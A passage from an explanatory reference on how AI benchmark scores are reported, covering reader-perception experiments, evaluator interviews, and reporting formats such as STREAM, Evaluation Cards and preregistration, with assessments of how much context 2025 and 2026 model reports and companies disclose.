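The effect sizes are in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.66 means a randomly chosen person from the oversold group would rate the model's intelligence higher than a randomly chosen person from the undersold group about 68% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

This probably understates the pages' effect. Participants hadn't used a model yet, so only the page could influence them, and a third of each group had seen the page for the middle model. The effect of seeing the best model's page rather than the weakest model's was therefore probably about 1.5 times as large, or one point on the seven-point scale.

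Using the model narrowed the gap in ratings between the groups but didn't close it. On these tasks, a false page changed people's opinions of the model but not the quality of their work, which depended on the model they had really used. But buyers and officials often have to judge a model before they have used it much, when the page may be most of what they have to go on.

The experiment has two important limits as evidence about missing context. First, the oversold and undersold groups read false pages, and no group read a page that was true but incomplete. Second, the model's name and release year changed along with the scores, and a reader can guess that "GPT-5" is better than "GPT-3.5" without seeing a score. Morabito and colleagues do cite earlier research in which both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected how much they trusted it.

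Other experiments have varied the language about AI instead of the figures. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered a survey before and after reading articles that described an AI system in either human-like or neutral terms. Researchers could test figures the same way by giving one group a score alone and the other the same score with a baseline. They would have to ask questions with right answers, such as whether the model did better than experts, because a change in opinion doesn't show which group was mistaken.

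### What professional readers say

Interviews can show what readers look for in a figure and what they can't find. Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff from nine organisations between February and April 2026 for Evaluation Cards, a proposed format for presenting test results. The paper's method description and participant list give 12 interviews, but its abstract and limitations section give ten.

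Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy staff were concerned about whether others could repeat a test from the published details. All the policy staff wanted to know who had reported a result. They also wanted clear conclusions, because they have little time to piece together technical details. People in both groups had trouble telling whether scores from different sources were comparable.

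These answers show what the participants felt they lacked, not whether they had made mistakes. Someone who notices that a report omits the test settings may be frustrated, but is less likely to be misled than someone who doesn't notice. The interviews may also overstate the demand for more information. Reuel and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and asked them "What information is typically missing when reviewing model evaluations?", which assumes that something is missing. Of the 12 people listed, seven work in North America, and none is an ordinary customer or a journalist.

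People who create tests have similar worries about how others use them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports on interviews with developers of safety benchmarks. One participant said it was generally unclear what a good or bad score meant, except that it let a company say its product was okay. Another feared that such scores could give model developers "a false sense" of safety. Both know the field well, but they were describing how they expect other people to read a score.

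### Don't experts already know how to read these figures?

One objection to adding context is that the main readers of model reports are specialists, who know that a benchmark score isn't a school mark. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this, based on interviews with 19 people in the US who worked with AI in research, product development or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute measure of a model's capability. One engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

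Hardy and colleagues found that in product teams, a bad score was more likely to stop a model's release than a good score was to secure it. One software developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision based on a benchmark. But another participant said he got very nervous when people told him a model was ready to launch because of its score, so some of his colleagues were less careful than he was. Many participants were chosen for their recognised expertise, and people may describe themselves as more cautious than they are.

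Evidence from medicine also gives reason to doubt that expertise protects readers from being misled. Screening for breast cancer reduces deaths from the disease by about 25%, which means roughly one fewer death per 1,000 women. When researchers asked 150 gynaecologists what the 25% meant, 31% answered that screening would save 25 or 250 women out of every 1,000. Akl and colleagues found no overall difference between health professionals and the public in how a figure's format affected them. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, the page influenced frequent chatbot users about as much as other people, though frequent users aren't necessarily experts on benchmarks.

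Expertise can't replace information that a developer hasn't published. Reuel and colleagues report that three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. An expert would suspect that the organisations had used different settings, but couldn't tell which settings mattered unless all three had published theirs.

### Can more context make a figure harder to understand?

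A long list of test conditions may hide the one fact a reader needs. *EvalCards* (2025) warns that too much technical terminology makes reports hard to understand, especially for non-experts. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one interviewee wondered how many people would read that much information on the job. Another thought the standard model card was fantastic for an engineer building a model, but wasn't sure what the engineer's client needed.

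These concerns are reasonable but mostly about detail that doesn't help readers interpret the result. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that technical results with little context can make decisions harder, and that leaders often need a simple summary of value and risk. The virology score in the invented example could come with such a summary: "The model scored 60%, and virologists averaged 52% on a harder version of the test." This gives the main comparison and its main weakness. The settings can go in an appendix for people who want to repeat the test.

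Some results are hard to summarise briefly. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) reports that people who worked on machine learning for public bodies found it hard to explain performance to colleagues without technical training. Accuracy was the wrong measure when the cases of interest were rare, but most of the better measures lacked a clear everyday analogy.

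Nobody seems to have tested how much context readers of AI figures can use before it confuses them. Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases*, used a design that would suit the question. They told 1,169 people in Denmark about the benefit of a heart treatment in one of four formats and asked whether they would accept it. They then showed everyone all four formats with a picture, to see how well people's first decisions matched their later ones. A study of AI figures could show readers the score alone and then add the baseline, the test conditions and the confidence interval.

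### Can a baseline mislead?

A developer can choose a baseline that flatters its model, for example by comparing it with novices when experts are available. A baseline can also mislead when it wasn't chosen to flatter. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) gives the example of a paper entitled "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". The paper compared the system with children on one test, but many people took this as a claim about the system's verbal or even general intelligence. A program doesn't have a mental age, because its strengths and weaknesses don't match those of any person. The score alone would probably have misled fewer people.

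The experiment by Morabito and colleagues suggests the same thing, since the pages that changed people's opinions already included a comparison with other models. Adding a comparison doesn't keep readers from being misled if the comparison is wrong.

The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues requires developers to describe the people behind a human baseline. They must also justify the human figure they use, unless it is an average or the same kind of measure as the model's. A developer that compared its model's average score with that of the lowest-scoring expert would therefore have to explain why. Readers may still skip the explanation, however, and Yamagishi's participants misjudged risks even when they had all the necessary numbers. Developers could do more to prevent flattering comparisons by choosing the baseline before they see the model's score and using the same one for the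 next model.

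## What reporting formats have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed several formats that specify which context to publish with a figure. The most detailed one for tests of dangerous capabilities is STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Other formats cover the benchmark, the conditions under which an outside auditor worked, the plan for a test, or an incident.

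### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM, published in August 2025, has eight authors, including staff from METR, GovAI, Stanford University and SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test. It builds on an older checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti, which the three lead authors each expanded separately before merging their drafts. Twenty-three outside experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society commented on the merged draft. Five people also scored two real model reports with a near-final version to see whether their grades would be similar.

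The company reviewers probably made the standard more practical, but the team also changed or removed criteria that the reviewers considered too sensitive.

| Group | Number of criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would show the model has or lacks the capability, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
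| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to get the best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human results, or another comparison and the reason for having no human one |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected improvements, the time allowed for review, and disagreements |

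A test has to meet between 19 and 23 of the 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if a model does, and neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Of the five baseline criteria, three apply if there is a human baseline and two if there isn't.

### How does the scoring work?

Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" part. A report gets one point if it includes everything in the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it includes only the minimum, and nothing if any of the minimum is missing.

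A developer gets half a point for uncertainty by reporting a measure such as a confidence interval, with its confidence level, and a full point by also reporting how many times it ran the test. "56%, plus or minus 14 points" would score zero, because a reader can't tell whether the range is a 95% interval or something narrower. "56% (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%)" would get half a point, and adding "from one run" would make it a full point.

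For a human baseline, developers must at least report basic facts about the participants, their result and their testing conditions. Full credit also requires the uncertainty of the result, how the testers recruited and motivated participants, and how long participants spent on a typical question. The developer must include all this in the model report, even if the benchmark's original paper already contains it, so that readers don't have to piece the comparison together from several documents.

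A developer can leave out the human baseline if it would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe to obtain, or if models are already so far ahead of experts that it wouldn't be informative. The developer of a weaker model can instead show that a stronger model scored higher. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a "ratcheting" effect, because small increases from model to model add up.

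STREAM also covers falsification. A developer that concludes its model isn't dangerous must state which results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. For full credit, it must also report whether it registered this rule in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, but a developer that reports it didn't can still get full credit. A developer can also get full credit for explaining why it never compared an automated grader with human graders. Since STREAM grades only the reporting, a perfect score doesn't show that the developer took these precautions.

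The points can also mislead because all criteria count equally. A report loses as much for each missing criterion on its human baseline as for not stating how many days the safety team had to review the results, although the baseline usually matters more for interpreting a score. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so they don't treat a high total as a pass.

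### A STREAM entry for the invented virology test

The virology test at the beginning of this reference had several scores, each of which gave a different impression of the model. The table shows how a developer could report them in a shortened STREAM entry. The details it adds are also invented.

| Group | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The test measures whether the model can work out why a virology experiment failed. This could help someone with a science degree but little laboratory experience to make a known virus. A score below 45% would be strong evidence that the model can't give expert-level help, because 11 of 16 virologists scored higher. A score of 45% or more would call for further tests. The developer set this mark before testing. The test doesn't cover manual skill. Sample question: "A cell culture turned cloudy overnight. Which of these could explain it: bacteria, yeast,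 a broken clock, a missing label?" The model correctly chose bacteria and yeast. This question is easier than most. |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | The test has 50 questions, and the model took all of them. Each has four options, and an answer earns a point only if it includes every correct option and no others. Three virologists employed by the developer wrote the questions and the answer key. Two outside virologists checked them, and the developer removed four further questions on which they disagreed. |
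| Model elicitation | The developer tested the released model, which has refusal training, and an otherwise identical copy without it. It didn't try to bypass the released model's safeguards, since the copy shows what the model can do without them. Both versions received an instruction to reason step by step, had no tools, and could use up to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) per question at temperature 1. The appendix contains the full prompt. |
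| Model performance | The copy without refusal training scored 56% (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%), and the released model scored 46% (32% to 60%). Each took the test once. The released model refused eight questions. The average is the main result because every question counts equally. |
| Baseline performance | Sixteen virologists with doctorates averaged 52% (95% confidence interval 44% to 60%) on the same questions. The developer recruited them from two universities, so they may not be typical. They had four hours and could use the internet but not AI. They received $150 an hour and a bonus for scores above 60%, and spent about four minutes on each question. |
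| Results interpretation | The developer can't rule out that the model gives expert-level help, so it has added filters for dangerous biology requests. This test was the most important evidence, and a test of experiment planning also contributed. Scores below 45% here and below the beginners' average in planning would have led to the opposite conclusion. The developer registered this rule with an outside institute before testing. Better prompts may add about five points within six months, and the next model will probably beat the virologists. The safety team had nine working days to review the results. Two of its seven members wanted to base the decision on the released model's 46%. The head of safety disagreed because attackers may bypass the safeguards. |

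The entry is about a page long and gives most of the context that was missing from "60% on a virology test". It also shows that the developer's decision depended on whether the model scored above 45%, not on whether it beat the virologists, which 50 questions were too few to settle. Even whether it cleared 45% is uncertain, because the interval for the 56% starts at 42%.

The entry also lets outside readers find weaknesses in the test that they otherwise wouldn't know to ask about. The developer's own staff wrote the questions, the sample of virologists is small, and a single run can't show how much the model's answers vary.

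### What if the details are dangerous?

STREAM lets developers redact parts of a sample question as long as readers can still judge how complex the task is. One of its examples hides the name of a pathogen and the steps of a protocol, but still shows that there were four steps and about 600 words.

Some information, such as how testers got past a model's safeguards, is too sensitive to publish even in this form. The developer can instead give it to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and confirm in the model report that it has done so. The independent party then writes a statement about the information, called an attestation, for the developer to include. A developer that does this loses no points for leaving the information out.

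An attestation is more useful if it describes what the outsiders examined and what they concluded. In the virology example, an institute could write that it had reviewed the method for removing the model's refusals and considered it thorough. A statement that the institute had received a description of the method would show only that the developer had shared it with an outsider. Readers also have to trust that the outsiders are independent and competent, which is harder if the developer chose and paid them.

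McCaslin and colleagues also didn't want to make companies reveal proprietary methods, which probably makes companies more willing to use the standard. An attestation should therefore specify whether something was withheld for security or business reasons.

### Does STREAM cover other risks?

McCaslin and colleagues call their published standard "version 1" and expect to revise it. It was still current in October 2025, when Reed and colleagues compared model reports with it, partly to learn which criteria are hard to meet. GovAI's page on the standard presents only the chemical and biological version.

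The STREAM paper describes the standard as fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Much of it would carry over, since a hacking test also has a number of tasks, a scoring rule and a model version. But agentic tests depend more on the harness and on limits on time and computing, so a cybersecurity version would probably need more detailed criteria for those.

STREAM isn't sufficient for uplift trials, which compare people with and without AI, but the paper offers preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run such trials. It recommends that researchers report how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, whether the models' safeguards were on, and how they kept the control group from using AI. If people in the control group use a chatbot at home, the measured uplift will be too small.

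*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes a single format for reporting the risks of AI models that developers use internally. The format is meant to satisfy rules in California, New York and the EU. IAPS notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before its public announcement. A model report published at launch would have come too late to inform outsiders about the risk during those weeks.

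### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers to fill in a form. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues introduced Evaluation Cards in June 2026, which instead uses software to collect published results and present them on a website with warnings about missing context. It combines a shared repository of test results, automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and public catalogues of models. To decide what a good report should contain, the team reviewed 52 papers and extracted 730 recommendations.

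The software places every score on a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. A family is a group of related benchmarks, and a composite is a package that combines several benchmarks. A split is part of a benchmark, such as the algebra questions in MATH, and the metric is the scoring rule. Some scores have no composite level because their benchmark doesn't belong to a composite.

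For example, Stanford's HELM Capabilities package reports a mean score of 0.634 for a version of GPT-4o, along with its scores on five benchmarks, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The software splits this record into six results. It lists the 0.713 next to other organisations' MMLU-Pro scores, and labels the 0.634 as a summary to keep it out of the general rankings. Without that label, a reader who saw only "GPT-4o, HELM, 0.634" might compare the average with another model's score on a single test.

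Four signals then warn readers about problems with a result.

| Signal | What the software checks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the source gives the temperature and the maximum answer length, plus the test plan and limits for agentic tests | Repeating the test may require other settings too |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark contain information | Thorough documentation can describe a bad test |
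| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | The sources themselves state their relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or organisations differ by more than 5% | The check ignores chance |

(The 28 fields have nothing to do with STREAM's 28 criteria.)

The fixed 5% limit is too strict for short tests and too lenient for long ones. On a test with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, which triggers a warning even though luck could easily explain the difference. If two organisations report 80% and 83% on a test with 10,000 questions, the difference triggers no warning, although it is almost certainly not due to luck.

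The completeness score partly depends on whether the software has a description of the benchmark. For GPT-5, benchmarks with a matching automatic description scored 93%, and the others scored 11%. A low score may therefore mean that the software hasn't processed the documentation, rather than that the benchmark's creators published none.

Readers can choose between two views of the same information. The research view lists missing settings and explains differences between scores, for example by noting that they "diverge by 0.07" and that temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt also differ. The summary view is the default and is meant for policy staff and other non-specialists. It replaces the list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented," and also states what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its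 intended use. The summary view suits the policy staff whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, who wanted clear conclusions. But neither view shows whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the law.

Automation saves developers work but introduces errors. The software has to recognise that "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" refer to the same model, and that two similar names may refer to different benchmarks. When the team checked samples of 200 names, the software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If it merges two different benchmarks, it may warn about a disagreement that doesn't exist. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the site, asks readers to report mistakes and tracks corrections.

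### Describing the auditor and the benchmark

An outside audit can be superficial if the auditors had only two days and couldn't test the model without its safeguards, yet it may still look more trustworthy than a developer's own test. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting this kind of context. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary, it includes the auditors' resources, their access to data and computing, and whether anyone independently reviewed their work. These details help a reader judge how much weight to give an audit that found no problem.

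*Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes a questionnaire for describing a benchmark rather than a particular model's result. It covers five subjects: context, scope, structure, method and alignment (here, how well the test measures what it is supposed to measure). The paper includes completed factsheets for ImageNet (which tests image recognition), HumanEval (which runs the code a model writes) and MT-Bench (where another model judges the answers). Developers can refer to a benchmark's factsheet instead of describing the benchmark again in every model report. The factsheet can't replace the report, though, because it doesn't contain the settings a developer used.

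### Writing down the plan first

All the formats so far describe a test after it has been run, which leaves room for selective reporting. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring below the rule-out mark in any one run. If the developer runs the test once with each of eight prompts and publishes only the lowest score, the chance of a reassuring result is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, assuming the runs are independent. The report could still describe the published run accurately and completely.

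In preregistration, testers record their questions, methods and planned analysis before they see any results, so readers can compare the plan with the report. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts the practice to AI tests. Under its protocol, testers set goals, design the test and plan the project, then register all of this before they begin. They can change the plan later, but have to explain how and why. The protocol is mainly for small and medium-sized teams without established procedures, although large developers can use it too.

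Carro and colleagues criticise major developers for giving little reason in recent model reports for their choice of benchmarks and for not disclosing whether they ran others. They also object that factsheets written afterwards can "wash questionable practices a posteriori", that is, make a poor process look respectable. The second criticism also applies to STREAM unless a developer registers its rules in advance.

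Preregistration is more convincing if the testers can't already know the result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) ensures this by preregistering tests for models that haven't been released yet. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, including rules for which future models would count. They then tested six models released after that date, using the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and the other five to check whether the result held up.

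A developer can't copy this design directly, because it has access to its model long before release. A dated plan proves that the plan existed on that date, but the developer could already have run the test in private. The plan would be more convincing if an outside group kept the questions secret until the developer had registered it.

*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* points out that preregistration also doesn't guarantee construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, although it can make researchers more aware when their measurements drift from what they meant to study. A developer could register a virology test that has little to do with making a virus, follow the plan exactly, and still learn very little about the danger.

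### A common form for incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* in February 2025. The framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened, what harm it caused and what kind of AI system was involved. If governments and companies use the same criteria, they can combine their reports and look for patterns.

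The framework is a form for individual incidents, so to calculate a rate from completed forms, a reader still needs usage figures, which usually come from the companies. A format for publishing incident rates would have to include the number of users, conversations or test runs in the same period, and how the company looked for incidents.

### What each format covers and how much work it takes

| Format | What it describes | Who provides the information | Likely effort |
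|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A model's results on chemical and biological benchmarks | The developer, with help from outside testers | A page or more per test |
| Evaluation Cards | Published scores from many sources | Mostly software | Little for developers, but constant maintenance for the site's operators |
| Audit Cards | The conditions of an audit | The auditors | One checklist per audit |
| Eval Factsheets | A benchmark | Its creators | One questionnaire per benchmark, plus updates |
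| PREP-Eval | The plan for a test and any changes to it | The testers | Planning beforehand and record-keeping throughout |
| OECD framework | An incident | Whoever reports it | One form per incident |

Most of these formats can work together. For the virology test, a factsheet could describe the questions, a registered plan could show that the developer chose the 45% mark in advance, and a STREAM entry could present the results. Evaluation Cards could show whether anyone else got a similar score.

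### Are checklists worth the trouble?

Developers often write model reports in a hurry before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues argue that developers can still complete STREAM's long checklist, because careful testers already have most of the information needed and many criteria take only a few sentences. They provide a three-page template and suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best. They also hope to save developers time by making clear what to include.

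This is convincing for facts such as the number of questions, but the total number of criteria is still large. A developer with six multiple-choice tests, each with a human baseline, would have to meet 15 criteria for each test and five for the whole report, or 95 in all. Some answers, such as the model version, would be the same for every test, but others, such as how the virologists were motivated, may require asking another organisation. This much reporting is more reasonable for the few tests that determine whether a model is safe to release than for every score in a launch post.

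Ghosh and colleagues are more pessimistic about forms, arguing that people have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand and that it duplicates work already done for model reports. Their software avoids both problems, but it can only collect what someone has published. If a developer never disclosed the temperature or the number of experts, the software can only show that the information is missing. Evaluation Cards therefore work best if developers also follow a format like STREAM.

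Developers may also learn to meet a format's requirements without telling readers anything useful. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions. For instance, they ask about the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed. Specific questions are harder to answer with empty phrases, but a developer could still give every required detail and make the most important one hard to find.

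Some formats score reports, which can tempt companies to advertise a high score as if it were a safety rating. Ghosh and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and admit that they can't fully prevent it. They publish a completeness score but don't give letter grades or set a pass mark. STREAM awards points, which makes progress easier to track but the result easier to misuse in advertising.

None of these formats makes a bad test good, and McCaslin and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They argue that outsiders can criticise a test only if they know how it worked, and that developers can then learn from each other's mistakes. Preregistration may improve tests more directly, because testers have to think through the design while they can still change it.

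These formats help only if developers use them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require such reporting in papers about the safety of the most powerful models. The rule would apply when a model's training computation exceeds a set amount or when a paper presents evidence of dangerous capabilities. The conference could enforce the rule by rejecting papers that don't comply, which isn't possible with a voluntary checklist. But developers publish model reports on their own websites, so the rule would affect only the safety claims they also submit to the conference.

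## How much context do published reports give?

Even the most detailed model reports leave out some of the information that the proposed formats include, and most benchmark results published elsewhere come with far less context. The apparent size of the gap depends on which reports researchers choose and what they count as missing.

### Three reports from 2025, graded against STREAM

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues graded three model reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published them between April and June, before STREAM existed. The researchers chose reports on leading models from companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks, and excluded companies that had published no report on their flagship model or gave too little detail to grade. The average report at the time would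 therefore probably have scored worse than these three.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them graded the report separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and invited objections. They still think reasonable people could disagree with some grades, since the criteria leave room for judgement.

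For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one test in one report met the criterion at least partly. For eight of those 16, a test met the criterion fully. No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly.

The figure of 16 out of 23 (70%) is based on the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, so it doesn't describe any single report. Individual tests scored lower.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
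|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risks | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench, on biology research tasks (the report's highest count) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology, and knowledge related to weapons (the report's highest count) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The difference between 70% and these lower figures suggests that developers could improve a lot by copying each other. Some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores, were already in the benchmark's original paper, so developers only had to repeat them. Care varied even within one report. OpenAI clearly explained that it had turned ProtocolQA from a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one, but for the virology test it named the easier answer format without explaining how that format might affect the scores.

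### What all three left out

Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no report met: an example question, a full description of the elicitation, and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

An example question matters most when outsiders can't look at the test themselves. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 gave results for a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which covered biological weapons and specific steps in making them. From that description, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, and a high score would be much more worrying if it had to plan. With only 33 questions, the 95% interval for a model that gets half of them right also extends about 17 points in each direction.

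Developers may have left out examples because they feared helping attackers or letting test questions leak into training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can redact the sensitive parts, as STREAM allows, and that publishing one question reveals far less than publishing the whole test. Elicitation methods can be valuable to attackers and competitors, so for those methods Reed and colleagues recommend an attestation from an independent party.

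The third omission matters most for interpreting a threshold decision. OpenAI set indicative thresholds in advance but kept them internal. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how it would combine the results, so a reader can't work out what the developer should conclude if a model passes two thresholds out of three. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 still had this problem 14 months later.

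Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer publish in advance a list of possible results that would indicate a much higher risk than it expects. The list wouldn't be binding, and the developer could revise its interpretation later if it learned something new. Developers can reasonably object to fixed rules while the science is so immature, and this proposal would leave them most of their flexibility. Readers could also see when a company had changed its mind.

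The researchers have the impression that model reports have become more detailed over time, but they didn't measure this, and three reports from one spring can't establish a trend.

### Could anyone rerun the tests?

Most published scores don't come from long model reports. For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues ran the site's reproducibility check on 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule in June 2026. The check looks for a few settings, such as the temperature and the maximum answer length.

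At least one setting, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length, was missing in 96.5% of cases. The maximum answer length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%, so at least 93% must have lacked both. Every result from an agentic test also lacked the test plan and the limits on the run, a serious gap because scores on such tests depend heavily on the setup.

Third parties reported somewhat more of the basic settings than developers did. In 180 cases, the developer and a third party had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. Differences in the models or benchmarks tested can't explain this gap.

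The way the site gathers its data might explain part of it. Some results come from converters that read the output of common testing programs, which can include the settings along with the score. A score from a launch post may come without them. If a developer gave the temperature in an appendix and nobody entered it into the shared repository, the software would count it as missing. The 0.0% is therefore good evidence that developers' settings rarely appear where people compare scores, but weaker evidence that developers never publish them.

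Settings also affect the result. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature when they use Claude Fable 5.2. A tester who follows that instruction has no chosen temperature to report, so the software could flag a missing value that no one can supply.

Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had three of the 28 fields of information they looked for, or 10.7%. The median is low mainly because a high percentage depends on having an automatic description, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one so far. MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam that has one, had 26 of the 28 fields.

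The collection covers only language models, and it over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest, most advanced models. Results that nobody contributed or collected may differ from the included ones in ways that Reuel and colleagues couldn't estimate. The 96.5% is a share of this collection, not of all AI test results.

### Do reporters disagree 7.2% or 51.9% of the time?

Readers who doubt a score usually can't compare it with one from another party. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

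The other 1.8% amount to roughly 900 pairings. Reuel and colleagues report that the parties' scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 7.2% of these, or about 65. They also grouped scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and scoring rule. In 94 of these 181 groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale.

They present the two figures as equivalent, but the denominators are very different. The 181 groups can cover at most 181 of the 900 or so pairings. In the remaining 80% or more, the parties had probably published nothing that could be compared directly. One party might have reported the average for a whole mathematics benchmark, and the other only the score on the algebra questions. Those pairings can't show a disagreement, but they still count in the denominator of the 7.2% figure.

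The 51.9% figure is more useful for judging whether a second tester would confirm a score, because it covers only cases where a comparison was possible. Its 95% interval is about 45% to 59%, if the groups are independent. The figure may not apply to scores that only one party has reported, since testers don't choose at random which results to repeat.

Some of the disagreements may also come from mistakenly matching scores for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the site lists a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. A reader who saw only the flag would know to be careful but wouldn't know why the scores differed.

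Results from outside the developer are scarcest where they would help most. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure is encouraging, but it leaves out private tests of dangerous capabilities that nobody entered into the collection, and companies often use those tests to decide whether to add safeguards.

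### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, up to 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and some came from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

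Two of the areas are relevant to published figures. Risk assessment covers how companies test for dangerous capabilities and who checks the tests. Information sharing covers what companies disclose more generally.

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− | 2.01 |
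| Meta | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | D− | 0.33 |

The information-sharing grade is a poor measure of how well a company explains its scores, because it depends partly on whether the company answered the institute's own survey, endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and supported safety laws. Anthropic's B+ could therefore change even if its model reports stayed the same.

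The grades themselves lack some context. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential and doesn't report how much the experts disagreed, so a reader can't tell whether the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is meaningful. The 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is surely too small to matter. The index also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table but C+ in its text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

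The evidence behind the grades is more informative than the grades themselves. For the flagship models it examined, the institute found some description of elicitation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none from the other four. Reed and colleagues found that no report described elicitation in full. These findings are compatible because the institute recorded whether a company named its techniques, such as giving the model tools or removing its refusal training, whereas under STREAM a report should give enough detail to judge how well the company used them.

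Some reports give scores but no judgment of risk. xAI compared Grok 4.1's scores on biology tests with human scores but didn't assign the model a risk level. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software, but presented the score only as a measure of ability. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

No company reported an uplift trial for the model the institute examined. Anthropic had run trials with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and a laboratory trial had included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers have to rely on written tests and expert opinion to infer how much the newer models help novices.

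Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness across the industry more broadly. The institute cites the October 2023 and May 2024 editions as earlier work, but they are too old to show what companies disclose in their 2026 reports.

### A small check of three reports from 2026

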